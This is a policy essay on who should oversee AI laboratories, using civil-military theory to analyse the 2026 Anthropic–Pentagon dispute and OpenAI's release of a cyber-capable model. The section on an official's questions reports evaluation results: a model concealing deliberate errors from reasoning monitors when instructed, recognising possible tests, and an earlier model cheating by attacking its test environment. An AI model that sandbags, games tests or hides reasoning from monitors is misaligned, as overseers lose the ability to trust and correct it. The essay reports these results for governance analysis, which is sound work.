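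A more serious worry is that the laboratories supply most of the knowledge on which any rule would depend. They know which tests their models can pass and which dangers are easy to fix. Amodei admits that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Amodei's answer is embedded evaluators. But thezvi reports that the laboratories have not given these evaluators access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another for its own use.

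The proposals for cooperation raise a similar difficulty. OpenAI has lobbied for protection from antitrust law so that competitors can share information. Laboratories may well need this protection to warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models, but companies that are allowed to discuss how fast to develop their products can also more easily avoid competing. Amodei argues that companies should set standards together in the meantime because legislation is slow, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Legislators could easily use those standards as a first draft of the law.

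This gives legislators good reason to distrust the laboratories' drafts, but little reason to want the laboratories to stay silent. If Congress heard nothing from them, it would depend on them just as much and know less. Congress would do better to hire its own experts, who could tell it when a proposed test is too easy.

### What Huntington would forbid and Janowitz would accept

Huntington would forbid election spending by both companies and executives, and he would reject most of their lobbying. Under his strict version of neutrality, an expert may explain the likely effects of a bill but may not campaign for it.

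That rule would divide some of the September statements in two. Pachocki's warning about risk is close to the professional advice that Huntington expected from officers. Amodei goes well beyond it when he recommends a policy towards China, opposes limits on state laws and, in his November essay, supports particular bills. Huntington would also have disliked the employees' letter, because more than a thousand signatures apply pressure without adding to the technical case.

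Janowitz objected to partisanship but not to political involvement, so he would accept much more, including open lobbying, essays by executives and a letter asking the government to prepare for a danger. He would still object to paying for campaigns, though he might be reassured that Anthropic and OpenAI's president funded opposite sides, as he was by the split among American officers. He would have had less reason for reassurance by the autumn, when the two companies' public positions had moved much closer together.

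Huntington and Janowitz would both expect officers to accept a lawful decision after losing the argument. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Amodei answered with a second essay. A general who did this would look insubordinate, but the president had given Anthropic no order, and Amodei was mostly asking Congress for a law, which is ordinary for a citizen.

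### A narrower rule

A laboratory cannot avoid political subjects, so it cannot be neutral if neutrality means having no position on policy. In June 2026 the government used export controls to hold back Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity fears, and a company in that position has to argue with officials. Declining to comment on a bill can also help whichever side is winning. A laboratory's executives may become partisan without noticing, as Brooks found with officers who believed themselves apolitical.

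Armies also deal with political matters. Wars and defence budgets can decide elections, but generals do not fund political campaigns. They can abstain because their profession's norms apply to all of them and the state funds the army whoever wins. Altman described the laboratories' different situation in June when he said, "You can't hold us to a different standard than all of our competitors." He defended the industry's right to "fight back" with money, although he also said he would like to see money out of politics altogether.

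A more realistic rule would bar laboratories and their senior executives from funding election campaigns and have them give their technical advice in public. It would have to cover donations to groups that support candidates of both parties, because Leading the Future and Public First both describe themselves as bipartisan. A ban on "partisan" donations might apply only to the separate $25 million that the Brockmans gave to a super PAC supporting Trump. The rule would also have to cover personal gifts, or companies could leave the giving to their presidents.

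This would keep most of what Huntington wanted from neutrality. A new government would have less reason to see a laboratory as the other party's ally, and legislators could weigh a laboratory's warning about a model without wondering whether it was funding their opponent's campaign. Publishing the advice would let independent researchers challenge it, although laboratories would need to share some details about weapons or security flaws only with officials. The rule would not stop a laboratory from drifting towards one party if the parties disagreed sharply about regulation. Anthropic angered the Trump administration with its policy views before it pledged anything to Public First.

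Political neutrality would probably have to be voluntary, because the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in Citizens United opened the way for corporations to spend freely on elections. Even if every laboratory accepted it, investors could keep donating. Anthropic's and Amodei's $21 million would disappear, along with any further gifts from the Brockmans, while Andreessen and Horowitz could go on funding Leading the Future. The election campaign over AI might therefore become more one-sided than it is now.

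## Who would count as the civilian authority over an AI laboratory

Huntington and Janowitz both assumed that officers had a legitimate civilian superior and disagreed mainly about what would make them obey. At least six bodies could claim that authority over a US AI laboratory: the president and his departments, Congress, the courts, the states, the company's own board, and the public. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon brought several of them into conflict.

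### What each body can order

The president can tell federal agencies which AI products to buy and which to stop using. His departments can also restrict what a laboratory sells, as they did with the export controls of June 2026. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, the administration lifted the controls a few weeks later after agreeing on guardrails with Anthropic. But an order to a private company needs a basis in a statute or the Constitution, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War.

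Congress can pass laws that bind both the laboratories and the president, and it controls the money for defence contracts, but it is badly placed to supervise anyone from day to day. One of the laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic requires the defence secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Secretary Pete Hegseth had sent six identical notices with no discussion of such measures. Congress did not ask him for more information.

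Courts can cancel an order, but only after somebody sues, and judges usually defer to the executive on national security. Courts do not choose the military's suppliers. States can impose duties on laboratories that do business there, as California and New York have, and Delaware law sets the duties of Anthropic's directors, but no state can tell the Pentagon how to use a model.

Only a company's board can order the chief executive to stop a training run immediately and dismiss him if he refuses. A board is civilian, but it is not a public authority, because its power comes from shareholders and incorporation papers. Staff can also overrule a board, as OpenAI's did in 2023. The public elects the president and Congress and can refuse to buy a product, but it cannot instruct anyone directly.

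Laboratories therefore take routine orders only from a body with no public mandate, while public bodies mostly act through contracts, statutes and lawsuits. Huntington, who thought the Constitution divided authority over generals too much, would have found no chain of command from public bodies to the laboratories.

### From contract to ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to Judge Lin's order, the usage policy for military customers let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It had granted Anthropic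 a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth made this a general rule on 9 January 2026. His memorandum, which included the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract through which the department buys AI services.

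Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. It also said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could be grave. Amodei wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail and did not question the military's expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

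Officials still grew suspicious. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that defence officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive also asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but defence officials had begun to ask whether they could depend on Claude in combat.

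Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that many other Pentagon suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the first treated Claude as too dangerous to buy and the second treated it as essential. Amodei replied publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

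Some staff at Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitors, also signed the open letter on military uses of AI. In March, employees of both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They filed it in their personal capacities, and their employers were free to do business with the Pentagon. In the California case, 38 people who work on AI wrote that the government's measures would chill "professional debate" about the technology's dangers.

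### The designation and the courts

Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic and accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

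The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two procurement laws. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems, but according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, one concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the other covers manipulation of a product by "any person". The government's whole rationale in the California case was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract.

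Anthropic challenged the "adversary" designation before Judge Lin in California and the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March Lin suspended the measures before her. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her remark that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude". The Pentagon was still using Claude at the time to support its bombing campaign in Iran. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It gave more weight to the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war than to one company's financial losses.

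In May the Pentagon reached agreements with eight other companies. Hegseth's memorandum required the "any lawful use" clause in all such contracts, so these companies presumably accepted the term Anthropic had refused. The agreements weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, but they also support its argument that the Pentagon had no need to punish it, because other suppliers were available.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. In her view, the government had also stretched a law about covert sabotage to cover an open disagreement over a contract. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all business between Anthropic and military contractors. They also dropped their main technical claim, that Anthropic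 could alter Claude or switch it off during an operation; the company cannot access its models once they are on military systems.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives do not matter under the law behind the designation. RedState quotes his view that the company acts "with noble intentions". Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of an essential contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that under the ruling a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated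 a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The definitions differ, so the two courts could reach different results without contradicting each other on the law, but their accounts of the facts are harder to reconcile. Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits through training, but Lin found, on evidence the government did not dispute, that the limits on military use existed only in the contract. The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block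 US Supply-Risk Label* reported. In California the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other AI models.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless Anthropic wins, contractors who use Claude in Pentagon work take a legal risk.

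### The best case for each side

The Pentagon has a strong case, independent of anything Trump or Hegseth posted. Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the defence secretary, and Congress decides which kinds of surveillance and weapons are legal. A supplier that adds its own limits is making rules for the armed forces without being elected to do so. If the law on surveillance is out of date, Congress can change it for every agency and supplier, whereas a clause in Anthropic's contract affects only Claude. According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the department wanted to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. If so, the dispute was mostly about who decides how the armed forces may use Claude.

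A commander also needs to know beforehand whether a system will work. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage". If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, an officer might have had to call a company during an operation. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond the two limits.

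Anthropic's best argument is that limiting a model to "lawful" uses protects people less than it seems to. A government can already collect more information about its citizens than its staff could ever read, and a model that can read all of it might let an agency learn things about Americans that legislators never thought to forbid. The executive's own lawyers also decide first what counts as lawful, and a secret programme may not reach a court for years. Congress could change the law. Until it does, a company that believes a use of its product will do harm has an ordinary right not to sell it for that use, and Anthropic did not try to stop the Pentagon from using a competitor's model.

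The laboratory's objection to autonomous weapons was also partly a manufacturer's warning that its product is unfit for a particular use. The Pentagon could answer that it tests each model before approving it and can judge fitness itself. That is a fair reply about reliability, but the laboratory would not have to agree.

Everyone in the dispute accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but they disagreed about whether it may also take measures that could ruin a supplier for refusing its terms. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If the government can impose losses like these on any supplier that refuses, it would have little need for the legal power to give orders.

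### The dispute under each model

The "any lawful use" clause requires roughly the same obedience from a laboratory that Huntington expected from an army. But he promised officers autonomy in return, so Anthropic's two refusals have to be treated differently under his model. Whether Claude can distinguish a soldier from a farmer reliably enough to fire without supervision is a technical question, and he would have wanted the Pentagon to respect the judgement of the people who trained it. How closely a government may watch its citizens is a political question, on which he would have expected the experts to explain the risks and then accept the government's decision.

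Huntington gives the expert no general veto, even on weapons. He lets the expert refuse an absurd order only when it has no political implications, and a decision to automate killing plainly has them.

Cohen would let the Pentagon challenge the technical judgement too, provided its officials learned enough to ask good questions. They did badly by that standard. Michael's memorandum relied on the mistaken belief that Anthropic could interfere with models already in use. Lin concluded that the company could readily have corrected this if the Pentagon had raised the concern.

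The punishment looks much more like what Huntington called subjective control. Hegseth attacked the company's "Silicon Valley ideology" and its links with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good. He promised the military a "more patriotic service". If the party in power chooses suppliers for their politics, civilian control becomes control by one group of civilians, and companies that want contracts will try to please that group.

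This interpretation depends on the government's motives, and the courts disagree about those. If the D.C. Circuit is right that the Pentagon acted over a contract term, the interpretation is much weaker. The evidence favours Lin's view, since Michael was still close to a deal after the designation, and ending a contract does not require banning unrelated business. But officials can genuinely worry about a supplier and also enjoy punishing it.

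Janowitz would ask whose values the two limits express, because he wanted civilian society to set professional standards. A company's founders are a very small part of that society. Anthropic said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which explains why the company cared but does not show that the country agreed. However, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs on Anthropic's side from well outside the industry, filed by retired senior officers and former service secretaries, 149 former judges, civil-liberties groups and Catholic theologians. A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

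The briefs are good evidence that the limits were not eccentric, but they are poor evidence of what most Americans wanted, because all of these people volunteered their opinions. Janowitz would probably have preferred Congress to decide, either by writing the limits into law or by openly rejecting them.

### A supplier can leave

All these readings treat Anthropic as something like an officer corps, but the dispute shows the limits of that comparison. Officers can resign individually, but an army that withdrew its services because it disliked a policy would be in mutiny. Turning down a contract is ordinary for a company, and the Pentagon had eight others to turn to. Feaver's norm that civilians have a right to be wrong requires an officer to carry out a bad decision, but it is hard to see why it would oblige a company to sign a bad contract.

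A company also has more freedom than a military officer to criticise the government. An American officer can be court-martialled for contemptuous words about the president. When the government acts as an employer or customer, it has some power to penalise what its employees and contractors say. Lin held that this power did not cover the measures against Anthropic, because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract and tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the rules for contractors.

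In practice, neither side could leave quickly. Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime. The Defense Production Act might have kept the company from leaving at all. A laboratory that the government can compel to serve is much closer to an army, so it matters much more who commands it.

If only one company could build the best models, its refusal to stay would work as the veto that Hegseth complained about. His complaint was weak in 2026, but it would become stronger if a single developer pulled far ahead.

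### When the superior is the one seizing power

Neither court had to consider whether the government itself was legitimate, but that question arises in Forethought's scenarios, where the plotter may be the head of state.

Huntington briefly discussed illegal orders in *The Soldier and the State*. An officer may disobey a politician who admits that he is breaking the law. If the politician claims to be acting legally, the officer should follow the courts. If there is no time to consult the courts, or their own legality is in doubt, the officer has to study the law and decide for himself, while giving great weight to the politician's opinion. Huntington conceded that when two governments both claim to be legitimate, the officer cannot avoid a political choice.

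This advice helps least during a seizure of power, because the president would insist that every step was legal and could finish before a court ruled. In Anthropic's case, the first injunction came four weeks after Trump's announcement, Lin's final decision came after six months, and the D.C. Circuit case was still open after almost nine. Judges may also defer to the president. Stanciuc quotes the D.C. majority's view that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. That rule is defensible in an ordinary procurement dispute but would be dangerous if the president were planning a coup.

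Janowitz's officers would not need to wait for a judge, because their ties to other citizens would make them reluctant to act against the public. But a president who tries to seize power may have millions of supporters, and an officer corps that resembles the public will include some of them. A divided army can still defeat a coup, because a coup needs many people to cooperate, but there is less protection in a divided laboratory, where a small loyal team with access to the best models might be enough to seize power.

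The other theories help even less. Cohen's unequal dialogue would give the plotter a better technical understanding of the systems he wanted to misuse. Under Schiff's theory, the outcome could count as concordance if soldiers and citizens accepted it.

Anthropic's two limits make more sense here than as rules for an ordinary government. Mass surveillance could help a ruler find his opponents, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on them. A supplier that withholds both from every government does not have to recognise a coup while it is happening. But it also withholds them from lawful governments, including one that might need autonomous weapons to defend itself against an enemy that has them.

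A laboratory's chief executive who wanted power for himself could abuse the same argument by claiming to resist a tyrant, much as Argentina's officers did. But a laboratory that only stops supplying a president leaves Congress, the courts and the voters to deal with him. If it turned its models against him, it would be attempting a coup of its own.

One company's refusal would probably not stop a determined president. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If so, a president could exclude any laboratory that trained its models to refuse him and buy from those that had accepted "any lawful use". Refusal would work only if most leading laboratories joined in. The brief from employees of OpenAI and Google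 suggests that some staff would want to, but OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

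## One release decision under each model

The Pentagon and Anthropic argued over how a customer may use a model that the company had already sold. Before that stage, a laboratory decides whether to release a model at all. OpenAI faced that decision with GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026, after its tests suggested that the model could attack well-defended computer systems without human help. The company published enough about its tests and procedures for outsiders to work out how the decision might have gone under other kinds of oversight.

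### Who decided to release Astra

OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems with no human involved. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal.

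On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The first customers received the model on 3 September.

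The ordinary version of GPT-6 Astra did not offer all of the model's abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this version completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that an attacker could use a particular flaw. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders, the model completed 92 per cent. OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

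The company's main account of these decisions, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), uses "we" throughout and does not name the person or committee that made them. For the release, the system card reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and "OpenAI leadership" determined that the safeguards were sufficient. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines leadership as the chief executive or someone he designates. That person makes every final decision and accepts any remaining risk. He also appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can decide without hearing from them. Leadership presumably also decided when to pause and restart training, although the published accounts do not confirm it.

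The board has its own check on the chief executive. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reports that the board's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of any model it considers unsafe. The framework also lets the board reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* says company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. But *Path to Astra* does not mention the committee, so it leaves open whether members examined the decision or only heard about it.

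The framework therefore gave the chief executive authority to accept a risk on behalf of everyone whose systems Astra might attack. He may have judged the risk well, but his company stood to profit from the release, and nobody outside it had to agree.

### Which rules bound the company

American officials saw Astra before its release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that they had requested no changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the release did not require the officials' approval.

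They were working under a June 2026 executive order that invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no power to license models or clear them in advance.

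The government did have blunter tools, such as the export controls it had used against Anthropic in June, and a company that remembered those might have found a "voluntary" request hard to refuse. But to stop Astra, an official would have had to stretch a law written for another purpose and probably defend that in court.

The European Union's powers are binding, but The Next Web notes that the European Commission can use them only once a model is on the market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documentation is inadequate or the Commission's scientific panel issues an alert. It can demand access to the model or its source code.

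California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, also applies to OpenAI. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and a company that ignores its own framework may have to pay a penalty. But the company still writes the framework, and no state official has to approve a release.

Two other forms of oversight came too late to affect the decision to release Astra. More than a week after the release, OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. The White House accord of 29 September, which is also voluntary, came later still. Under the binding rules in force when OpenAI made its decision, it could be punished for breaking its own policy and Astra could be examined after release, but OpenAI did not need anyone's permission beforehand.

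No government has applied any of the following four alternatives to the release of an AI model. The facts about Astra are documented, but what officials, evaluators or the public would have done with them is inference.

### Objective control: a public limit on risk

Under Huntington's bargain, a public authority would have decided in advance how much risk of a serious cyberattack the country would accept from a released model. OpenAI's staff would then have chosen how to stay within that limit, for instance by training Astra to refuse certain requests, monitoring its reasoning or restricting who could use it. They could have advised the authority on the limit but could not have campaigned over it.

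This would take the decision to accept the remaining risk away from the chief executive. Making a model refuse a dangerous request is a technical problem, but Huntington would not have left experts to decide how much danger hospitals and banks should have to live with, because that is a political question.

The authority would also decide whether OpenAI could lower its safeguards in response to a competitor, just as a minister would decide whether a general could relax a safety rule because a foreign army had done so. The framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them, and it does so under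 commercial pressure.

A limit on risk is difficult to turn into something that a laboratory can test. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of one set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the refusal rate is a poor guide to how many real attacks would follow a release. The prompts were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI has further safeguards that catch some of what the model fails to refuse. But a determined attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once.

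An official with no laboratory of his own would probably ask OpenAI's staff what the figure meant and accept their answer. He would have the formal authority to stop the release, but in practice he would defer to the people who wanted to make it. Military officers also influence how politicians understand risk, but they do not have a financial stake in going to war comparable to the staff's shares in OpenAI.

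Setting the limit would take at least months, and probably years if Congress had to pass a law. Applying it to Astra might then have taken no longer than the four weeks OpenAI spent. OpenAI would most likely have released Astra as it did, with the strongest cyber functions held back, but a public body would have approved the release. That approval would still have some value, because voters can remove the politicians who set a limit too high.

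### Integration: outsiders in the room

Janowitz would have worried less about who signed the decision than about who was present while the company made it. In a version of his model for laboratories, outside evaluators would follow an AI model from early training onwards, the advisory group would include members whom the chief executive did not appoint, and people would move regularly between laboratories, government and universities.

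Some of this movement already happens. When OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent, the members included Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the same committee. He had worked on AI safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests frontier models.

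Embedded evaluators could have made a real difference to the testing of Astra. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how easily humans or other software could monitor the model's reasoning. The system card reports that AISI had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working through tasks on its own, which is how the model would be most dangerous. In some long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries AISI needed were missing. An evaluator with an employee's access could have started weeks earlier and read the reasoning directly. This need not have delayed the release much, because the testing would have run alongside the company's own.

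But these evaluators could not stop a release. Janowitz relied on shared values and persuasion more than on vetoes, so the final decision would remain with the company's leaders and board. An evaluator who objected could warn the board or, if the terms of access allowed it, the public. A warning might be enough when executives are unsure, but it would be weak protection against an executive who had already decided to go ahead.

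The more likely failure is capture, in which the outsiders gradually adopt the company's view of what is reasonable. They would work beside its staff, depend on its permission to stay and perhaps hope for a job there. Financial News (2026) reports suspicions that AI companies recruit people from government and academia to influence regulation. Christiano kept a post as a technical adviser in the Department of Commerce but, to avoid a conflict of interest, will take no part in the government's work on OpenAI, including evaluations of its models.

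That precaution is right, but it means the government can no longer use one of its most experienced testers on one of the companies that most need testing. An army can send hundreds of officers to universities and still have plenty left. Far fewer people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, so each one who moves to a laboratory leaves a noticeable gap.

Janowitz would also have asked which parts of society the outsiders came from. Evaluators mostly share the researchers' training and social circle, so admitting them would widen the group less than it appears. A hospital's IT manager or a volunteer who maintains widely used software knows less about language models, but would have to deal with the consequences if Astra's safeguards failed.

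### Concordance: agreeing on the procedure first

Schiff's theory suggests settling the procedure before anyone knows which AI model it will apply to. The company, political leaders and citizens would agree on what counts as a dangerous ability, who tests for it, how long the tests last and who decides at the end. Only the person or body named in the procedure could then stop Astra's release, and the losing side would find it harder to claim that the rules were invented to hurt it.

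OpenAI's framework is a procedure of this kind, but OpenAI wrote it alone. The company published it long before Astra and broadly followed it, tightening its controls when it could not rule out the Critical level. The June order gave the government a role, but companies' participation is voluntary. Citizens have had no direct part in either. Congress might represent them, or a panel of randomly chosen people might hear evidence and recommend how cautious the rules should be.

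The negotiators would need to know less technical detail than the evaluators but more about what each side would tolerate. In Astra's case, a utility company might reasonably accept a two-month delay to have time to repair its systems, while a software firm might reasonably want the model at once to find flaws in its own software.

Reaching agreement could easily take longer than building the next model. Even a single company can struggle to keep its rules ahead of its models, and three partners with different interests would find it harder. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level about sixteen months later, and The Next Web reported on the day of the release that the company had been rewriting the framework since the Hugging Face incident.

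Deadlock is therefore the most likely failure, and it would favour the laboratory, which can keep releasing models under its own procedure until the partners agree on one. The partners could avoid this by agreeing that no model rated Critical may be released before then, but a company would have little reason to sign that. The three could also agree on something reckless, such as a quick release to stay ahead of China.

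### Unequal dialogue: an official who asks

Under Cohen's approach, a senior official would meet with the people who tested Astra and would have the right to question any finding and the power to refuse release. The system card contains several results that such an official could have used.

He might have started with the Critical rating. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating system and let it work with up to 64 assistant agents. In 29 hours it broke into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and it needed another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, also found Astra much stronger than its predecessor, which solved 34 of 226 challenges to Astra's 86. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The official would want to know whether the targets, tools or time allowed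 explained the difference from OpenAI's result. The answer could suggest that OpenAI had been cautious in its rating, or that Irregular's tests had missed something.

He could then have asked about the most encouraging result. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard tasks and a tempting but forbidden way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. In a simulation of ordinary coding work, the possibility of a test came up in Astra's written reasoning in 8.8 per cent of cases, more than three times as often as in its predecessor's. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". An official who had pressed OpenAI on this in August might have obtained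 that admission while it could still affect the decision.

The monitoring results warranted even more scrutiny. OpenAI relies partly on software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to answer badly on purpose and hide it, a monitor that saw only this reasoning detected less than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by Astra's predecessor. Monitors that could also see the model's actions caught every attack in the cheating test. Astra was also following instructions when it concealed its errors, so the result does not show that it would do so unprompted. But OpenAI wrote that if the model tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

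An official who heard all this might reasonably have told OpenAI to wait until the UK institute finished its tests. Of the four arrangements, this is the most likely to have changed the outcome, because it gives somebody outside the company a reason to look for weak points and the authority to act on them. It would also take longer, perhaps one to three months for a model like Astra.

Oversight by an official works only if the official knows enough to ask good questions, and the Pentagon did badly at this in its dispute with Anthropic. The NSA has experts who could question OpenAI on equal terms. But the NSA also breaks into foreign systems to gather intelligence, so it might welcome a model that finds new ways to break in.

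An official who may refuse a release for any reason could also use that power for partisan ends, delaying the model of a company that opposes the president and hurrying through one from a company that supports him. Generals face a milder version of this risk, since a president can replace them but cannot ruin them financially. Requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court would make abuse harder, but would also shift some of the official's final authority to a judge.

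### The results compared

The first row gives the procedure that OpenAI followed. Everything in the other rows, including the times, is an estimate.

| Arrangement | Who could stop the release | Information needed | Time | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's procedure in 2026 | The chief executive or his designee; the board could reverse him | The company's own tests and its advisory group's recommendation | Four weeks from first warning to release | The company judges its own risk |
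| Objective control | A public authority, if the model exceeds the agreed risk | A reliable way to turn test results into a level of public risk | Months or years to set the limit, then about four weeks | Deference to the laboratory's experts |
| Integration | The company's leaders and board, after outsiders have advised them | The same access that employees have | Little more than the company's own testing | Capture of the outsiders |
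| Concordance | Whoever the agreed procedure names | What companies, politicians and the public will each accept | A long negotiation, then days or weeks | Deadlock before there is a procedure |
| Unequal dialogue | A senior official with the last word | Detailed results, and independent experts to question them | One to three months | Partisan pressure |

### Why control may cost expertise

In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) explain why a government might hesitate to choose the arrangement in the table with the most control. A state that relies on outside experts wants them to be both highly skilled and obedient, but it cannot maximise both. The most skilled experts are the hardest to control, and tighter control makes them less useful because it restricts the independent judgement that made them worth consulting.

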